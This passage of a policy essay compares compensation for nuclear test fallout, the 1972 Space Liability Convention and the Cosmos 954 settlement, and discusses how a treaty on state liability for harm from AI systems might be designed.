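| Illness from French tests | Statute | €108 million awarded by 2025 | €108 million | 50 years from the first Saharan test, 44 from the first in Polynesia |

### Two cases against the race itself

None of these payments limited what the nuclear powers could do next. Two attempts to have the International Court of Justice impose such limits failed before the judges ruled on the merits.

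Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout from its open-air tests in the Pacific. They asked the Court to declare the tests unlawful but did not ask for money. France refused to take part, arguing that it had never consented to the Court deciding disputes about its national defence. In June 1973 the judges told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the case was pending, but France tested again later that year and in 1974.

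In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that the tests would move underground. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France and that the case therefore no longer had any purpose. Australia and New Zealand were spared further fallout, but the Court did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful. France went on to carry out 147 underground tests in Polynesia. New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995, but the Court refused because its earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

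In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm. It did not ask for compensation for the tests. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so the other six cases never began.

In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. A dispute exists only if the other state knew, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant opposed its position. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear powers at a conference two months before suing, but the majority thought the statement was too general to put any one of them on notice. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided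 it. The dissenters had a good point, since the Marshall Islands could have fixed the problem by sending a letter. But in 2017 Britain narrowed its consent to exclude nuclear disarmament claims unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also agreed to the Court's jurisdiction.

### Fallout is easier to trace than AI harm

Everyone knew the United States had exploded the bomb at Bikini. Japanese scientists could even deduce how the weapon worked from the ash on the Lucky Dragon's deck. Scientists also knew that radiation causes cancer, so a legislature could list the places, years and diseases that qualified for payment.

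Secrecy delayed claims. The United States initially tried to cover up the Lucky Dragon incident, according to American diplomats' recollections in ADST's *Japanese Fishermen and the Bikini Atoll H-Bomb Blast* (2013). The Marshall Islands settled in 1986 without knowing the yields of 66 of the 67 tests. The United States did not declassify those yields until the early 1990s.

AI harm would usually be harder to trace. If an agent shuts down a port, several governments and companies may have been running similar agents, and the best evidence may be logs that the responsible government can keep secret or delete. After a single known accident, a legislature could still presume causation and, for example, pay every patient whose treatment a hospital cancelled while its computers were down. A presumption would be much harder to write for a diagnostic model that slightly raised the rate of missed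 cancers in thousands of clinics, because there would be no equivalent of the list of downwind counties. Victims of a sudden AI accident would know at once that something had gone wrong and could demand the logs while they still existed, whereas downwinders often waited years for their cancers to appear.

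## How the 1972 Space Liability Convention works

Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for the damage its rockets and satellites do on the ground in other countries, even if nobody was careless. By contrast, no treaty obliged the nuclear powers to pay for fallout, so each largely decided for itself what to pay. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the convention, which had 100 parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). If either state in a dispute has not joined, the victim's state can still claim under general international law, but McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* warns that the victim's state may have to prove fault.

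### Which states have to pay

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972; full text in "The World and Japan" Database) has 28 articles. It holds the "launching state" liable. This is any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, even if the launch fails. Pedrazzi (2008) notes in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* that one accident can involve four or more launching states.

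Suppose Indonesia buys a launch from an American company, the rocket takes off from Florida, and a piece of it falls on a school in Portugal. The United States is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory, and Indonesia is one because it procured the launch. Under Article V they are jointly and severally liable, so Portugal can demand full compensation from either. If the United States pays, it can ask Indonesia for a share, but Portugal does not have to wait for them to agree on how to divide the amount.

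Portugal also doesn't have to show that the US government directed the company, which would be the hardest part of a claim over a private company's accident under the Articles on State Responsibility. Providing the territory for the launch is enough to make the United States a launching state. On the wording of the treaty, that status is permanent. A state that sells a satellite in orbit stays liable for it, and the sale does not make the buyer's state a launching state.

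### Fault counts only in space

Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable to pay compensation" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. The state claiming compensation must prove the damage and that the object caused it. The launching state is liable even if the company that launched the object followed every safety rule, or if lightning struck the rocket.

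Article VI provides the only defence. A launching state escapes liability to the extent that the claimant state, or someone it represents, caused the damage on purpose or through gross negligence. If a Portuguese scrap dealer cut open a fuel tank he knew was full of poison, the United States might not have to pay for his injuries. A launching state loses this defence if the activity that caused the damage violated international law. Force majeure, which can excuse a state under the ordinary law of responsibility, is not a defence.

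If one state's satellite damages another's in space, Article III makes the first state liable only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. According to Pedrazzi, the rule for damage on the ground is different because people there are bystanders, while satellite operators have chosen to take part in a dangerous activity. He adds that fault is hard to establish in orbit because there are no clear standards of care.

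Article IV combines the two rules. If an Indian and a Japanese satellite collide and the wreckage kills someone in Mexico, India and Japan are both absolutely liable to Mexico. They divide the compensation between themselves according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

The convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals (Article VII). It also excludes damage to foreigners while they are helping to operate the space object, or are near a planned launch or recovery site at the launching state's invitation.

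### A claim between governments

Victims cannot claim under the convention themselves and need a government to claim for them, as with other claims between states, but the treaty removes some of the usual obstacles. If a Brazilian tourist died in Lisbon and Brazil did not claim for her, Article VIII would allow Portugal to. If neither did, the country where she was a permanent resident could. Pedrazzi expects this rule to have little effect in practice.

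The claimant also doesn't have to go through the launching state's courts first. Victims may sue there, but their government cannot pursue the same damage under the convention while they do. The government normally has one year from the damage, or from the identification of the launching state, to present the claim, and it can revise the sum later if the full extent of the damage is still unknown.

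Compensation must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage (Article XII). The convention does not cap this amount, whereas treaties on civil nuclear accidents allow countries to limit what an operator owes.

The convention defines damage fairly narrowly, as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Pedrazzi thinks the drafters mainly had in mind the physical impact of a falling object, and perhaps contamination after an impact. Lawyers still disagree about whether harm from radio signals would count. In the 1970s the US State Department took the view that the convention did not cover damage to the ozone layer. Such damage would also have been very hard to trace to a particular launch.

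### A commission whose awards rarely bind

Either government can demand a Claims Commission if the two have not settled within a year of the claimant's notice that it has submitted its documents. Each government appoints one member, and together they choose a chairman. If they cannot agree on a chairman within four months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to choose one. A government cannot block the process by refusing to appoint its member, because the chairman then decides the case alone. The commission normally has a year to decide and must publish its decision.

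A state that joins the convention agrees in advance to let a commission examine claims against it, so Portugal would not have to find a court whose jurisdiction the United States accepts. But the commission's decision binds the two governments only if both have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation they must consider in good faith. The drafters hoped publicity would make a recommendation hard to ignore. Pedrazzi calls the lack of a binding decision the treaty's main flaw.

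The UN General Assembly approved the text in 1971 by 93 votes to none. Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstained, chiefly because awards would not be binding. A few countries, including Canada and Sweden, have since promised to treat awards as binding in disputes with any state that makes the same promise. The United States, Russia and China have not made this promise.

### Why the superpowers agreed

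The United States first raised the question of liability at the UN in 1959, two years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and proposed a convention in 1963. The negotiations took eight more years. Reis, the chief American negotiator from 1967, gives an account from the American side in *Some Reflections on the Liability Convention for Outer Space* (1978).

The Soviet Union was slow to take the subject seriously and left Hungary to put forward proposals. A US report on the 1965 session, from the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, blamed the lack of progress on Soviet unwillingness to sign new agreements during the Vietnam War. India helped break the deadlock by hosting informal talks in New Delhi in March 1969, and the Austrian chairman of the UN's outer space committee secured agreement on the details.

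By then both governments had accepted liability in general terms, in a 1963 UN declaration and in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Reis thought a claim under such a vague rule was unlikely to produce money. The United States wanted prompt compensation for its citizens if a piece of another country's spacecraft hit them. A victim in Kansas could never have found out whether a Soviet engineer had been negligent, so the rule had to impose liability without proof of fault.

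Reciprocity probably explains much of the agreement. Both countries' satellites passed over most of the world, including each other's territory, so each government could be a victim as well as a defendant. Both also needed other countries to tolerate their satellites overhead. Reis argued that the convention gave countries without space programmes a good prospect that the space powers would not "deal arrogantly with justified damage claims".

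The promise also looked cheap. In 1979 a Canadian newspaper counted at least 45 cases in which missile, rocket or satellite fragments had come down in a foreign country. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow, as Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, recount. (Students in Havana marched on the American embassy with cows and bulls to demand compensation.)

Both sides made concessions. Hungary's draft would have excused damage from natural disasters and let the launching state's own law decide how much a victim received, but the final text does neither. Hungary also wanted to deny every defence to a state whose space activity was unlawful, and a version of that rule survives in Article VI. Reis connects this proposal with the Soviet campaign against observation satellites. The Soviet bloc distrusted international arbitration, and the United States settled for a commission that could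 only make recommendations.

In a separate dispute, the Soviet Union wanted to ban private activity in space and the United States wanted to allow it. Under the compromise in Article VI of the 1967 treaty, companies may operate in space, but their state must authorise and continually supervise them and bears international responsibility for what they do. Pedrazzi explains that, on the prevailing reading, a company's conduct counts as the state's own. Private launches hardly existed at the time, so this concession placed little burden on the United States. The responsibility covers far more activity now that companies such as SpaceX carry out most American launches.

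The convention also did not limit the space race. Neither government had to launch less or accept inspections, and neither had to pay anything unless something it launched fell on a foreign country. Either could withdraw on a year's notice.

### Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977 to track American warships by radar. It ran on a small nuclear reactor containing about 50 kg of enriched uranium. Controllers normally moved such a satellite into a higher orbit at the end of its working life, so that it would stay up for centuries, but this time the manoeuvre failed. On 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over north-western Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

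The Soviet government had not warned Canada. Its ambassador said that day that there should be no sizeable hazard, because the reactor's design would make it burn up completely. Canadian searchers found that all but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally. Canada urgently asked for details of the reactor and received them in notes dated March and May, according to its Statement of Claim, which accompanies JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada declined a Soviet offer to send specialists but accepted American aircraft and equipment.

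Nobody was hurt and no building was hit, so Canada had to explain what the "damage" was. It argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up. It also argued that the satellite's entry violated Canadian sovereignty even without any damage. Schwartz and Berlin considered that second argument extremely weak under general international law and incompatible with the convention. The first is more convincing, because a state that could recover its costs only after debris had harmed someone would have a financial incentive not to clean it up.

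The search and clean-up cost C$13,970,143.66, of which Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, or 43%. Schwartz and Berlin explain that Canada asked only for incremental costs, those it would not otherwise have had. The armed forces would have paid their aircrews and owned their aircraft even if the satellite had never fallen. That probably explains why Canada claimed only 37% of the cost of the first phase, from January to April 1978, but 85% of the much smaller second phase, which ended in October. Canada also left out interest and the American help, which had cost the United States an estimated $3 million.

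Sources differ on when Canada made the claim. Schwartz and Berlin give 23 March 1979 in their main text but 23 January 1979 in a footnote that cites the Statement of Claim. Pedrazzi also gives 23 January, which is almost certainly right because a first claim in March would have been too late. The Soviet ambassador had confirmed on the day of the crash that the satellite was Soviet, so the one-year limit expired on 24 January 1979.

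Negotiations began almost a year later. After three rounds in 1980, the two governments signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981, more than three years after the crash. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, half of the claim and about a fifth of the operation's cost. The protocol's text, in UNOOSA's *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981), does not mention liability or the convention. It settles "all matters" connected with the satellite, so Canada also gave up the right it had reserved to claim for damage discovered later.

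Canada could have demanded a Claims Commission instead, but it had good reasons not to. The commission might have decided that clean-up costs were not damage, and even if Canada had won completely, the result would have been only a recommendation, because the Soviet Union had never agreed to treat awards as binding. The first risk has been smaller since 1992, when the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space. Under them, compensation includes the documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up, including help from other countries. The principles are not binding, but on the same facts Canada could now reasonably ask for the American costs too.

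### Later collisions and falling debris

The crash of Cosmos 954 still appears to be the only accident that has led a state to present a claim under the convention. According to Pedrazzi, no government had set up a Claims Commission as of 2008.

The most expensive incident since then that could have led to a claim was a collision in orbit. On 10 February 2009, the dead Russian military satellite Cosmos 2251 hit the working American communications satellite Iridium 33 about 790 km above Siberia. It was the first known collision between two intact satellites and produced thousands of pieces of debris, as LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability* recounts. No state made a claim. Because the damage was in space, the United States would have had to prove Russian fault, and no binding rule required Russia to remove a dead satellite. Russia could also have argued that only Iridium 33 was able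 to move out of the way. In addition, Article III covers only damage by one launching state's object to another's, and Russia was arguably a launching state of both satellites because Iridium 33 had gone up on a Russian rocket.

Small debris makes such claims even harder. In November 2025, a suspected debris impact damaged the spacecraft due to bring three Chinese astronauts home from the Tiangong space station, delaying their return by days. The National Law Review noted that current tracking misses an unknown number of tiny fragments that can still do real damage. To prove fault, China would first have had to identify whose fragment it was.

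Claimants do not have to prove fault for damage on the ground, but governments have still not made claims, mainly because the damage has been minor. In 1979, the American space station Skylab dropped debris over the Australian desert. NASA's general counsel promised that the United States would pay for any damage, but nobody reported any. The Orange County Bar Association's *Who Pays When You Get Hit by Space Debris* (2025) reports that pieces of Starlink satellites landed on several Canadian farms within a year. A metal ring weighing about 500 kg fell on a Kenyan village in December 2024, and parts of a SpaceX rocket came down near the Polish city of Poznań in February 2025.

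In June 2025 Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said her government was considering legal action over debris from SpaceX's Starship rocket, which the company tests just across the border in Texas. Mexico would have a strong claim against the United States for damage from a launch, since the convention covers attempted launches too. A claim for debris from an explosion on a test stand would be less clear, because the company was not attempting a launch.

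The best illustration of Article VII is a house in Naples, Florida. In 2021 NASA discarded a pallet of old batteries from the International Space Station, expecting it to burn up. On 8 March 2024 a piece weighing about 700 grams went through Alejandro Otero's roof. If it had hit a house in Mexico, the Mexican government could have demanded full compensation without proving that NASA had done anything wrong. The Oteros are American, so they asked NASA for about $80,000 themselves. (The pallet had gone up on a Japanese rocket, which probably makes Japan a launching state as well. It is uncertain whether Article VII would stop the United States from claiming against Japan on the family's behalf.)

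Michelle Hanlon, a space lawyer at the University of Mississippi, has suggested that a person harmed by debris could sue the United States for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, according to the space magazine ROOM (2025). That would be difficult for the Oteros. After *Laird v. Nelms* they could not rely on strict liability, and NASA would probably argue that discarding the pallet was a discretionary function. The United States therefore owes more to a foreigner than to its own citizen on the same facts.

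### How a state passes the bill to companies

Since a launching state is liable for private launches from its territory, it has a reason to make companies carry some of the cost. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this through launch licences. For each launch it estimates the "maximum probable loss", which is roughly the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The company must insure itself for that amount or show that it could pay it. The requirement is capped at $500 million, or at the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable price if that is less. The FAA required the full $500 million for Starship's first test flight in 2023. Separate cover of up to $100 million protects government property at the launch site.

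The policy must also protect the US government, so if the United States has to compensate another country, an insurer pays the first part. Taylor Wessing's *From orbit to courtroom* notes that compulsory insurance does less for an ordinary victim, who still has to establish a right to compensation before the insurer pays.

The government promises to pay outsiders' successful claims against the company that exceed the required insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. The company is liable for anything above that ceiling. Congress has to vote the money, and the promise does not cover wilful misconduct by the company. Congress created the scheme in 1988, partly so that American firms could compete with Europe's Arianespace, which had a similar guarantee from France. The scheme has always had an expiry date. The extension Congress passed in 2015 covers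 licence applications that the FAA received by 30 September 2025, and later applicants are covered only if Congress has renewed it again.

Suppose the FAA requires $200 million of insurance for a launch, and the rocket does $1 billion of damage in Portugal. If Portugal claims under the convention, the United States owes it $1 billion. The insurer covers $200 million and taxpayers pay the other $800 million. If the victims instead sue the company and win, the insurer pays $200 million and the government has promised to cover the rest, provided Congress votes the money. Either way, the company loses little more than its premiums and its reputation. Like Shavell's firm, it has little financial reason to guard against the worst accidents. The FAA tries to compensate by regulating safety directly, and it will not license a launch that exceeds its limits on risk to the public.

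For a launch to orbit, the required insurance normally ends 30 days after the satellite separates from the rocket, but the satellite may fall years later. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, proposed in 2018 that operators indemnify the United States against claims under the space treaties. It revised its debris rules in 2020 but postponed a decision on that proposal.

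Other countries shift more of the risk to operators. In Britain an operator has to indemnify the government against claims, though licences have usually capped this at €60 million for ordinary missions. Estonia may go further. Its cabinet backed a bill on 26 November 2026 under which a satellite operator might have to reimburse the state for everything the state had paid another country, whether or not the operator was at fault (Teige, 2026, *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance*). Operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident.

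Even a state with the right to recover everything from an operator can collect only what the operator can pay. If a small Estonian company with €60 million of insurance and €5 million of its own caused €500 million of damage abroad, Estonia could recover at most €65 million from it. Estonia would have to cover the remaining €435 million itself, because its debt to the victim's government under the convention does not depend on what it can collect from the company.

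## Adapting the space convention to AI

No state has made a promise for AI like the one Estonia made, and no treaty draft published in 2025 or 2026 appears to contain one. The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles. They would ban the largest training runs, put AI chips under inspection, and let members impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack a facility that breaks the ban. None of the articles, as summarized, provides for compensation.

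The space convention already covers one kind of AI accident. If a satellite crashes into a town, the launching state pays for the damage, whether a person or software steered it. But nearly every part of the convention would need rewriting to cover AI on the ground.

### Which states would have to pay

The "launching state" has several rough equivalents in AI.

The state where a company trained the model resembles the state that provides the launch site. Training a frontier model takes large data centres that are hard to hide, and a government can demand tests before the model leaves them. But a company can split training between countries or move it somewhere with lax rules, and other firms may alter the model heavily afterwards.

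The state where a model runs can order it to be shut down, but may know very little about it. A cloud company can move a customer's work between countries in minutes, and it usually cannot see what the customer's model is doing. A country that supplied only land and electricity would object to paying billions in compensation for harm the model caused.

The home state of the company that released the model is probably the best candidate for liability. The company decides when the model is ready and which safeguards it has, and its home government can license it. A company could move its headquarters to escape that oversight, so the state where it trained the model should be liable as well.

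The buyer's state is the hardest kind of launching state to adapt to AI. Indonesia becomes a launching state by buying a launch, but if every purchase of an AI service counted in the same way, nearly every country would be a launching state for every popular model. That would defeat the purpose, because the convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals. Portugal could lose its claim against the United States because a Portuguese hospital subscribed to an American model. "Procuring" would have to mean something narrower, such as a ministry ordering a system built for it.

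Tran gives an example that falls between these categories. A company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer, and the chatbot gives people false health information. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Under joint and several liability, a third country whose citizens fell ill could claim compensation from either government and leave the two governments to dispute how much each owes.

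The treaty would also have to specify which systems it covers. According to the International Institute of Space Law's *Space Liability*, the usual justification for absolute liability is that space activities are highly dangerous. That justification does not extend to low-risk software such as a spelling checker. A workable treaty might cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, plus any system that controls weapons, power grids or other dangerous equipment.

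### When the loss is money or data

The space convention's definition of damage covers personal injury and damage to property, so it would leave out much of the harm from faulty software. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies at $5.4 billion, mostly from interrupted business. No AI was involved, but a faulty AI agent with similar access could do the same.

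Covering every financial loss would go too far, because the losses spread without a clear limit. If an AI agent closes a port, the port loses fees, the lorry drivers lose work and the cafés near the gate lose customers. The Paris Convention on nuclear accidents offers a compromise. As revised in 2004, it covers economic loss that follows from injury or property damage, and the cost of measures to prevent further harm. An AI treaty could add the cost of restoring computers and data, much as Canada claimed for cleaning up after Cosmos 954. It could also cover the income that an essential service loses while it is shut down, but not the income lost by the cafés.

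The space convention's model is least suited to purely informational harm. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. A treaty between governments is poorly suited to such a complaint, and a minimum claim size would exclude it. Weil doubts that any kind of liability can deal with larger-scale informational harm, such as AI spreading misinformation or interfering with an election, because nobody could trace a particular loss to it.

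### Tracing a model to its source

Even under absolute liability, a claimant must show whose object caused the damage. Radar stations track satellites, and states have kept registers of them under a separate treaty since the 1970s. Nobody tracks AI agents this way. *How to Count AIs* points out that they have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and that what appears to be one agent is often several instances running on more than one model. An investigator might find that one company's model planned an intrusion and another's wrote the code.

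A register of models would help a claimant find out where a model came from. Under MIRI's draft, developers would have to report any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations, with its code and data, to an international body. MIRI wants this to stop dangerous training, but claimants could use the same records. The records would be less useful for finding out which copy of a model acted, and for whom. For that, the treaty would have to require operators to put identifying marks on their agents and keep logs. It should also let a tribunal presume causation if a government withholds or loses the logs. The International Court of Justice already shifts the burden of proof in some cases, but a written rule would make the result more predictable.

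Open weights make the convention harder to adapt. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. A launching state stays liable for a satellite after its owner sells it, and the same rule for AI would make the developer's home state liable indefinitely for what strangers do with the model. That state would then have a strong reason to forbid publication, even of very beneficial models. Ending liability on publication would be worse, since a developer could escape it by giving the model away. One solution would be to keep the home state liable for dangers that testing before release could have revealed, and to make the state of whoever altered the model liable for the rest. This would bring back arguments about fault, but only between those two governments, and the victims' state could still claim full compensation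 from either.

If hackers seize a satellite and crash it, the launching state is liable for the damage even though it is also a victim. This rule is harsh, but applying it to stolen AI models would give governments a reason to make laboratories guard their weights. Crootof similarly argues that strict liability for weapons would encourage states to protect them from hackers or deploy fewer of them.

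### Military systems

Cosmos 954 was a military satellite, and the space convention has no exception for military objects. Other treaties do leave out military activity. The nuclear liability treaties cover civil installations but not weapons, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, excludes national defence. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects that treaty's exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect also.

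An AI treaty with a military exception would leave out the systems whose victims have the fewest other remedies. A treaty might be able to separate accidents from combat. A state could accept absolute liability if its military AI agent escaped during an exercise and blacked out a neutral country, just as it would if its spy satellite fell there. Harm to civilians in a war needs separate rules, because the laws of war permit some of it.

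### An $8 billion accident

Suppose a company in state A trains a model and runs it on rented servers in state B. The model manages freight for customers around the world. Although nobody is careless, it makes a series of bad decisions that wreck port machinery and cut off hospital supplies in state C, causing $8 billion in damage.

Under ordinary international law, C would probably get nothing, because neither A nor B broke an obligation. Under rules like those for space, both are liable for the whole sum, so C can claim the full $8 billion from A. If A and B have agreed to share equally, A then recovers $4 billion from B. If B can pay only $1 billion, A bears the remaining $7 billion and C is still paid in full.

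Under a scheme that channels liability to the operator, the company would be the operator and pay the first $1 billion. Its home state would pay the next $2 billion, and nobody would owe the rest.

| | Company | State A | State B | Victims in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, equal shares | – | $4 billion | $4 billion | – |
| The same, but B can pay only $1 billion | – | $7 billion | $1 billion | – |
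| Operator, then its state, up to $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | – | $5 billion |

In the first two rows, the governments could try to recover some of the money from the company. In the last row, the victims bear 62.5% of the damage.

The ceiling also weakens the incentive to take precautions. Suppose the chance of this accident is 1% a year, and a safeguard costing $18 million a year would halve it. The safeguard would prevent $40 million of expected harm a year. With the ceiling, it would save the company $5 million and state A $10 million, so they would lose money even if they shared the cost. Under equal shares, it would save A alone $20 million, so A would have a financial reason to require it.

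All of this assumes the whole $8 billion counts as damage. If $6 billion were lost sales unconnected with any injury or physical damage, the space convention's definition would cut C's claim to $2 billion. The operator and its state would then pay the claim in full, and the capped scheme would appear to have worked perfectly even though it left $6 billion in losses uncompensated.

### What the nuclear treaties bought

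The capped scheme is modelled on the liability rules for civil nuclear power. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover a loss they could not estimate. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance available, which Tran puts at $50 million to $65 million, and committed federal money to cover losses above that amount. In Europe, the Paris Convention of 1960 and a supplementary treaty now provide at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its state and €300 million from the member states jointly. The Vienna Convention of 1963 has a similar structure but gives countries more freedom to set the amounts.

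Victims do not have to prove fault. They know whom to claim against because the operator alone is liable, even if a supplier's defective valve caused the accident. They normally have to claim in the courts of the country where the accident happened, a rule that is hard to apply when a model in B damages a port in C.

A nuclear disaster can cost far more than €1.5 billion. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, dozens of times the European total, with heavy government support. Japan belongs to neither system and does not cap its operators' liability. States that stay outside both systems, as China does today, owe nothing under the treaties. The Soviet Union had joined neither when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for the fallout.

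Germany and Austria objected during the drafting of the Paris Convention that channelling lets negligent parties escape liability. The objection is stronger for AI. A reactor's operator is usually a large utility with its own engineers, whereas an AI system's operator may be a start-up or a clinic that rents a model it cannot inspect. Tran thinks that choosing the right party to hold liable in such a fragmented industry may be nearly impossible. Trout would make the developers of the largest models exclusively liable, since they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. This seems right for defects in the model, but a company that connects a sound model to a chemical plant without any safeguards should not escape liability.

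Trout also identifies a flaw in the fee the American government charged for its nuclear guarantee. The fee depended on a reactor's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely. For AI, he proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on how risky experts judge the run to be. The experts, who would include the developers, would earn more for survey answers that prove more common than the other respondents predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. A state that had promised to compensate foreigners could use such fees to pass the cost to the companies creating the risk. The method has had little testing, though, and nobody has much data on how often AI disasters happen.

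### Compensation without a culprit

Tran also looks for models outside the nuclear industry. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme Covax and its partners compensated people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects, whether or not anyone was at fault. The scheme worked even where courts barely functioned. A small levy on each dose funded it, and a charge on computing power or on sales of AI services could fund a similar scheme for AI.

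The main objection is that a public fund could leave companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses, because most AI development is commercial, whereas vaccines protect the public. Tran reports that few scholars support schemes paid for entirely by governments, except where the state is closely involved in the activity or gains directly from it. That exception covers military systems, state laboratories and probably a private laboratory that a government is pushing to win a race.

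Tran does not go as far as proposing an institution. The paper's reason is that the United States and China distrust each other, disclose different amounts about their systems and each want to keep any lead they have. A fund also requires a rough estimate of how much it may have to pay. An insurer can estimate the cost of bad advice from chatbots, but not of an error in a system that helps control nuclear weapons.

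The International Law Commission's 2006 principles are less ambitious and easier to adopt. Each state should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance or another financial guarantee and, where appropriate, set up an industry fund. If these fall short, the state should make sure that more money is available. It should also open its courts to foreign victims on the same terms as its own citizens. In the $8 billion case, the burden would fall first on the company and then on the state responsible for the activity. The principles set no ceiling, so they do not rule out recovering the last $5 billion. But they are not binding, and hardly any state has applied them to AI. They also define the operator as whoever was in command or control of the activity when the accident happened. If nobody was supervising an AI agent, several companies could each claim that someone else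 was the operator.

### Enforcing each other's judgments

Weil's proposal deals with companies' liability and leaves states' own liability unchanged. He worries that strict liability in one country would drive developers to another. Victims could still sue them where the harm happened, but a judgment is worth little if the company keeps its assets elsewhere. He therefore suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. In the example, victims would sue the company in C, and A's courts would make it pay. If the company had $3 billion, the victims would recover at most that amount.

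A general treaty of this kind, the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, already applies in the European Union and Britain, among others, and the United States has signed it. It would not help much with AI. A tort judgment against a foreign company with no presence in the victims' country normally qualifies only if the case concerned death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in that country. A model running on servers in B may not meet the second condition. The convention also excludes the activities of armed forces and leaves states' immunity intact. A treaty for AI would have to drop the location requirement, which resembles the American "entire tort" rule.

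Governments might find this easier to accept than a promise to pay from their own treasuries, but they would have to trust each other's courts. After the $24 billion judgment in Missouri, China is unlikely to agree to enforce whatever an American court awards, and American companies would not want to depend on a court in Wuhan. Countries with similar legal systems could start with a treaty among themselves, and a company that wanted to do business in those countries would have to pay the judgments against it. The treaty would not address harm from a government's own AI.

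### War torts

Crootof's 2016 proposal is the one aimed at states, which she argued should be strictly liable for what their autonomous weapons do. A victim could almost never prove carelessness in the design or use of a machine that acts unpredictably, and a negligence rule would also let a careful state deploy as many of these weapons as it liked without being liable for the harm they caused. Under Crootof's proposal, the state's only defence would be to prove that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

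A victim's government may have political reasons not to bring a claim, so she also suggested independent officials, "International Representative Plaintiffs", who could sue a state on behalf of the people it had harmed. She suggested a special tribunal as well, which a powerful state might accept more readily than the International Court of Justice because the tribunal would hear only one kind of case.

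She argues that states might agree because they are more willing to pay than to admit wrongdoing. The United States offered money to the families of the Iranian airliner's passengers within days of shooting it down, but it never accepted blame. A "war tort" would let a state pay without the stigma of a war crime. She also predicts that after a terrible accident with no guilty individual, the public would demand a culprit and courts would stretch criminal law to supply one, so governments should prefer to pay. Her account of these motives is plausible, but ex gratia payments already let a state pay without admitting fault, and they let it choose the amount.

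The 2016 version defined a war tort as a serious violation of the laws of war, so the villagers with machetes in Pacholska's example might still have had no claim. Crootof (2022), in *The Case for War Torts*, extended the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, lawful or unlawful, whatever the weapon. She left open whether claims would go to a court, a claims commission that works like an insurer, or a combination in which victims choose between a quick payment and a lawsuit.

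Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability*, objects that she applies domestic tort law to war with too little adjustment. He would require reparation only for losses caused by breaking the laws of war, and would let only states claim it. He worries that her scheme doesn't clearly separate harm that the law permits from wrongs that it forbids. Under her scheme, an army that lawfully bombs a weapons depot and damages nearby houses would owe the same kind of compensation as one that bombs the houses on purpose.

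The distinction is worth keeping, and a scheme can keep it and still pay the householders if it calls the payment compensation for a lawful activity, as the space convention does. Abraham's limit would also exclude the accidents that Crootof designed war torts to cover. Hathaway and Squires (2026) observe in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that international law often requires no payment for innocent civilians whom a state kills, and that civilians often go unpaid even after unlawful attacks. No government has adopted a war torts scheme.

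### Would states join?

Most countries have no frontier developer but could be harmed by AI, so a treaty that made only developers' states liable would cost them little. They would lose interest if it also covered the states where models run. Ireland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates host large data centres for foreign companies, and under joint and several liability each could face a claim for all the damage from an accident that someone else caused. A narrow definition of the launching state would win more votes, but the treaty would then depend almost entirely on the United States and China.

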